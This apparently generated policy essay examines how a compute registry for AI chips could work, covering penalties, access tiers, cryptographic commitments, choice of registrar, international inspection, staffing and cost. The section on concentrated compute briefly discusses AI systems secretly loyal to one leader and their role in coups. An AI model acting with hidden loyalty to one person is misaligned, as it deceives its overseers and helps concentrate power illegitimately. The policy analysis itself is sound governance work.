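Reallocations are the hardest to define. A developer that moves 30,000 chips from serving customers to training a new model signs no contract and sends no invoice, so nobody outside the company has a record of the move. A scheduler may also move thousands of chips back and forth every day. The reporting duty could cover only moves of more than 12 million TPP to a single training run that the company expects to last over a week. A company could split a run into six-day pieces to avoid reporting, so the registry should treat runs that continue training the same model as one run.

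### Corrections, penalties and honest mistakes

A registrar should never overwrite an entry. Each entry needs two dates, one for when the fact became true and one for when the registrar learned of it. If Harbour admits in August that Fenwick was its tenant in May, the registry should show Fenwick as the tenant from 1 May, and also show that it listed Larkfield until 30 July. An official who approved a shipment in June can then prove what the registry showed at the time.

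Late returns should carry a small fixed fine, but a fixed fine won't deter a company from telling a serious lie. In 2025, US export law allowed a civil penalty of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a company with 5,000 H100s, worth $125 million at an assumed $25,000 each, $375,000 is 0.3 per cent of the value of its chips, while twice their value is $250 million. Hiding a tenant involves no sale, so the registry would have to base the fine for that on the rent.

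Fines work on companies that have assets to lose. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026) lists multimillion-dollar penalties against Cadence, Exyte and Applied Materials, all established businesses. A shell company that holds 5,000 chips for a month may have no money to pay a fine. Withholding supplies is a stronger threat to firms that need more chips. Convergence Analysis suggested that the United States could enforce worldwide transfer reports by closing American supply chains to companies that refused.

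Time limits also matter, because chips may pass through several owners before anyone notices a false entry. Torres Trade Law reports that David Peters, who led export enforcement at BIS, asked Congress in February 2026 to lengthen the five-year limit on export cases. Under that limit, an official who discovered in 2033 that somebody had lied in 2027 would be too late to bring a case.

Companies also need a reason to admit honest errors. Under a well-tested scheme in American aviation, a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension, even if the regulator finds out some other way. NASA collects the reports and removes the names, so pilots don't have to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them. BIS also reduces penalties for voluntary disclosure, generally by half, but the company has to confess to the agency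 that can punish it. According to Holland & Knight, BIS has told data centres to disclose past violations, and they must decide whether to do so on these terms.

A compute registry could promise not to fine a company that finds its own mistake, reports it within thirty days and can show that it still has all the chips. The promise should cover the false entry but not any illegal sale it concealed. Otherwise, a smuggler who heard that inspectors were coming could file a correction and escape punishment for both the entry and the sale.

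Some supporters of chip registers also propose a refundable deposit. The chip maker would pay perhaps 5 per cent of the price of each new chip, and the chip's registered owner would get it back in five yearly instalments. At that rate, the deposit on a $25,000 chip would be $1,250, repaid at $250 a year. Only a few chip makers would have to take part, and each unclaimed instalment would point the registrar to a chip worth asking about. But a smuggler whose customer pays several thousand dollars above the list price could afford to lose $1,250. If chip makers added the deposit to their prices, it would also tie up money that small companies need.

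### What a discrepancy should set in motion

Most mismatches will be routine errors. For example, Harbour might report renting 512 chips to Larkfield while Larkfield reports 521, because someone swapped two digits. Software can send both companies the same question and close the case when their answers agree.

If they still disagree after a week, a staff member should ask for the contract, the bills and the scheduler log. After thirty days, the registrar would mark the entry as disputed, and suppliers could hold back new chips until the company resolved it. An inspection would follow, and the case would go to a prosecutor if the inspector found evidence of a crime. A gap above 12 million TPP would lead to an immediate inspection, without the early steps.

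A disputed mark could stop a delivery worth a billion dollars, so the company should be able to challenge it before an appeal panel within a few days. The registrar should also have to give written reasons for the mark. Without those rules, an official could badly damage a company over a clerical error, or act on a grudge and claim it was a clerical error.

### Who may look at the entries

Some advocates of a chip register want everything in it to be public by default. They note that the IAEA publishes the locations of its members' nuclear reactors, and that a public list doesn't need guarding. Outsiders would also check it for free. Reporters, for example, traced the rack in Shanghai using a serial number they found in a loan filing, and campaigners counted the infants listed as company owners in Britain.

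A public list of tenants would reveal when each developer started a large training run, and a cloud company's rivals could contact all its customers. According to The Jakarta Post, most operators in Malaysia have already promised their clients confidentiality.

Attackers are a real danger, but the danger can be overstated because anyone can already find the largest data centres. Epoch AI's public database covers nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity. An attacker would gain more from details such as which hall holds the newest racks, how the racks connect and who has administrator access. A thief would want the sale records, because they show which company is about to receive a lorryload of chips.

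A fully confidential registry protects all this only as long as nobody steals the database. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Secrecy also hides the registrar's own failures, so outsiders wouldn't know if a tenth of the entries were nonsense.

Tiered access is the best of the three because the records differ so much in how much harm they could do. It would need clear rules for each kind of record, like these:

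| Record | Who can read it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Company, ultimate parent and total capacity in a broad band | Anyone | Each quarter |
| Site, by town | Anyone | After a year |
| Status of one chip or rack | Anyone who enters its serial number | At once |
| Beneficial owners | Journalists and researchers who apply | Within days |
| Tenants and large allocations | Investigators with a named case | At once |
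| Hall, network links and administrators | Inspectors assigned to the site | Before a visit |

The serial-number search would help banks and second-hand buyers. A bank searching the serial number of a rack offered as collateral in Shanghai might learn that the rack's last confirmed location was Malaysia, but it couldn't download a list of other racks. The registrar would have to limit the number of searches per user, because serial numbers often run in sequence and an attacker could guess them.

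### Proving a total without opening the entries

Totals are the simplest way to publish information about confidential records, but they can reveal more than the registrar intends. Suppose a country's total rises from 400,000 H100-equivalents to 460,000 in a quarter when only one company opened a data centre. Anyone can work out the size of the new site by subtraction. Statistical offices therefore withhold a total if too few firms contribute to it or one firm dominates it. In a country with two AI data centres, the registrar would publish nothing or combine the figure with a neighbouring country's.

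Readers of a total also have to trust whoever added it up, though cryptographic commitments reduce that need. In a basic commitment, Harbour combines an entry with a long random number and publishes a hash of the two. If Harbour later changed the entry, it would no longer match the hash. The random number stops outsiders from working out the entry by hashing every plausible number of chips.

Ordinary hashes can't be added together. In 1991 the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published a commitment that can:

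C = g<sup>x</sup> × h<sup>r</sup> mod p

Here *x* is the number of chips, *r* is a random number that the company keeps secret, and *g*, *h* and *p* are public. "Mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. A toy version with *g* = 2, *h* = 3 and *p* = 23 shows how it works for a company with two tiny sites:

| | Chips | Random number | Calculation | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 3 | 2 | 2<sup>3</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> = 72 | 3 |
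| Site B | 4 | 5 | 2<sup>4</sup> × 3<sup>5</sup> = 3,888 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 2<sup>7</sup> × 3<sup>7</sup> = 279,936 | 3 |

The company publishes the two sites' commitments, 3 and 1, then announces a total of seven chips and the sum of its random numbers, also seven. Anyone can multiply the two commitments and check that the result, 3, matches the commitment for the total. Nobody learns how many chips are at each site. Real systems use far larger numbers so that an outsider can't work backwards by trial and error. Nobody must know how *g* and *h* are related, because anyone who did could make a false number match a commitment.

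A company could still lower its total by inventing a site with minus 5,000 chips. To rule this out, the company would also provide a range proof, a calculation that shows a hidden number isn't negative without revealing it.

The mathematics can't show that the company committed to the right numbers or included every site. An inspector would still have to choose sites at random, have the company open the commitments for those sites, and count the chips. The method is most useful where a company or government is willing to prove that it is below a cap but not to reveal where all its chips are.

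### Choosing a registrar

An export-control agency already has legal powers and many of the records a registry would need. Convergence Analysis thought the quickest way to start a US registry was for the president to order the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), to create one, though the president usually can't give BIS more money without Congress.

BIS has drawbacks as a registrar. It has no general authority over chips that stay in the United States. It also decides on export licences, so a company might fear that an awkward registry entry would delay an unrelated application. Other officials can direct its work too. BIS announced, for example, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November 2026 rule. Foreign companies would therefore have reason to wonder which parts of the government were reading their tenant lists.

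An independent regulator would have a narrower task and leaders whom ministers couldn't easily replace. But it would need a new law and budget, and legal protections for its leaders can fail. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law that created the commission limited the grounds for removing them.

The chip makers could also set up an industry body to run the registry. The US brokerage industry has such a body, FINRA, which charges its members fees, examines them and can expel them, under the supervision of a government commission. Chip makers know their products and could refuse to supply anyone who didn't register. But Nvidia would be helping to police its best customers, and companies would worry that rivals could see their records.

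The independent regulator is the best choice to run a national registry. Chip makers can supply much of the data, and BIS can ask for the entries it needs in export cases. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* treats writing the rules, enforcing them and checking compliance as three separate stages of one system, like a tax code, tax collection and an audit. Giving those stages to different bodies would stop a registrar from changing a threshold to catch a company it disliked.

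### Registries between rival states

No national registrar would satisfy both the United States and China. An international body could work for both, but two rivals can also exchange detailed records without one, though either side can stop sending them. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia gave each long-range missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier, exchanged full lists twice a year, and notified each other of many changes within days. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired three years later.

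One way to run a registry among countries that distrust each other is to have an international non-profit publish the whole register, so that no country has to trust the people who keep it. National regulators would investigate false entries. This would work among governments that want the truth and only doubt each other's competence. But a government that wanted to hide a cluster could tell its own regulator not to look, and the non-profit couldn't force an inspection.

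Scher and Thiergart assume that governments may spend billions of dollars on cheating. In their scheme, foreign inspectors would check a random sample of the registered chips. Where someone could remove chips and return them between visits, cameras would watch the chips continuously and guards would control the perimeter. Because customers could still use the chips over a network, Scher and Thiergart would also prefer to keep them at a few large sites. They aim to make cheating much harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long.

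They also consider automatic checks by the chips themselves, but each country would fear that the other had built a secret weakness into the hardware. Both would have to examine the design and test finished chips before relying on them. Inspectors and cameras can start sooner, though governments would have to let foreigners into their most valuable data centres.

The draft treaty against superintelligence, which would also have countries declare their clusters, would have a technical body check the declarations. Member governments could pass it intelligence about suspected sites, and it could demand inspections of those sites. The hard part is deciding when a demand is justified. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can request a surprise inspection of another, and the executive council has 12 hours to block it by a three-quarters vote. In the convention's first 25 years, no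 country requested one, perhaps because a false accusation would have been embarrassing.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which countries agree on lists of sensitive goods but each issues its own licences and nobody inspects. This model could suit allies who want their national registries to use the same form, but it would do little to reassure the US government about hidden clusters in China.

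An international registrar also has to report violations to somebody. The IAEA's board can refer a country to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. If either vetoed action, the other members would know about the violation but might have no agreed response. The US and Chinese governments could each keep a full copy of the registry and both sign its hash every day, to stop either from altering the evidence.

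### Concentrated compute and the registry's keeper

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed cooperation from many others, such as soldiers and officials, whom advanced AI could replace. They worry about AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to one leader, and about a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. As a partial remedy, they want several independent groups to know what those systems can do.

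A register of allocations could give warning of such a plan. If the head of a large developer moved half its chips to a project that only five employees knew about, the filing would show how much compute the project received and who authorised the move. The board or a legislative committee could then ask what the project was for. A register of chips alone would add less, because outside researchers can already name the owners of most chips.

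However, the warning might not come, because someone planning a coup would presumably lie about the purpose and could use an existing model on chips that appeared to be serving ordinary customers. Publication after a year would also be far too late. At least one body outside the executive, such as a legislative committee that includes opposition members, should therefore see large allocations within days.

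The opposite argument is that a registry makes its keeper more powerful. A president who controlled it would know which rivals had compute, when they planned to use it and which cloud company to pressure. His officials could hold up a competitor's purchase by marking its entry as disputed. In an emergency they would have a list of chips to seize. The risk would be greater if the government could also switch chips off. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that need an operating licence from an international regulator. Whoever controlled both the registry and the licences could find a rival's cluster and shut it down.

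Which danger is greater depends on who is more likely to abuse power. Even a government registry helps guard against an ambitious company. But it could make an ambitious government more dangerous if officials could see everyone else's compute while nobody could see theirs. This is the main reason to include government and classified chips in the registry.

Chip makers could register a chip sold to an intelligence agency as "government, sealed". Auditors with security clearance would check the site and the number of chips, and a legislative committee would receive the total. The auditors would also have to check that a contractor wasn't hiding its commercial chips under a secret contract. A rival country wouldn't accept a sealed total without some way to check it, but checks can be possible despite military secrecy, as when New START inspectors visited nuclear missile bases.

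Splitting custody of the registry's data would limit what a single official could do. The registrar could keep companies' names in one database and their allocations in another, and encrypt the link between them. The key could be divided by a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 42. Somebody draws the line *y* = 42 + 7*x* and gives the registrar the point (1, 49), a court (2, 56) and the national audit office (3, 63). Any two of them can combine their points to draw the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 42. One point alone doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any value.

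That arrangement would fail if two of the bodies answered to the same person. Officials could also copy the records they open, so the registry would need to log every search, with the official's name and reason. The audit office should keep a copy of the log that the registrar can't edit, and ask officials about a random sample of searches. Misuse by individuals is a realistic worry. The Associated Press found in 2016 that American police officers had been fired or suspended or had resigned more than 325 times in three years for misusing confidential databases.

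Investigators could see a company's tenants for a named case, but they should need a court order to search across many companies. A judge who hears only the government's side may approve nearly every request, so a lawyer with security clearance should argue for the companies. Sastry and colleagues also want compute rules to include legal safeguards, exclude small users, and lapse when governments no longer need them. Excluding small users may protect more people than any limit on access to the database, because nobody can misuse records the registry never collected.

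### Staff and money

US experience suggests that funding for enforcement grows slowly and in bursts. The congressional audit office, GAO, found that funding for BIS roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its positions rose from 403 to 585. About 60 per cent of the extra money came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS used it mainly for controls related to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and for a new office on technology supply chains. BIS had no long-term plan for its workforce.

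By the middle of 2025, enforcement agents had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to the BIS (2025) budget request. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that the bureau had 12 export-control officers abroad and wanted 30. It asked for $303 million for 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, Congress raised its budget by 23 per cent, to about $235 million.

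Jeffrey Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that enforcement was still "spread too thin". The table combines his figures with the bureau's total from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*.

| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
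| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |
| Whole bureau's budget | $235 million | $450 million |

The increase from 12 people abroad to 25 may be partly due to a difference in definitions, since Kessler's figure covers enforcement officials in general. The request for 2027 also includes 38 engineers to help with licensing and give technical evidence. A registrar would need similar people, and AI companies can pay them more than it could.

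Staffing is a problem as well as funding. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) describes licensing delays and staff departures at BIS as its duties grew. If BIS ran the registry too, managers would be tempted to move registry staff to licensing whenever an important exporter complained.

Nobody has run a compute registry, so any estimate of the staff it would need is rough. Suppose it had 2,000 registrants worldwide. Tracing each company's ownership once a year would take about 45 analysts. Quarterly returns and event reports might raise 1,600 questions a year, which would take seven people to handle if each question took a day. Checking a random sample spread over 95 sites would take 760 working days if two inspectors spent four days on each visit, including travel. Doing this every quarter would take 14 inspectors.

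That makes 66 people, or perhaps 100 with managers, lawyers and security engineers. BIS spends about $408,000 per enforcement position, so 100 people would cost around $41 million a year. That is about $2 for each of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count.

A fee of that size would hardly matter to an owner, and it would free the registrar from yearly fights over its budget. But a few cloud companies would pay most of the money, so the law should set the fee and give them no say in how the registrar spends it. A treaty registry would cost more, because it would need cameras, guards and inspectors from several countries. The IAEA's safeguards have cost roughly €150 million a year, and nuclear facilities don't replace most of their equipment every few years, as data centers do.
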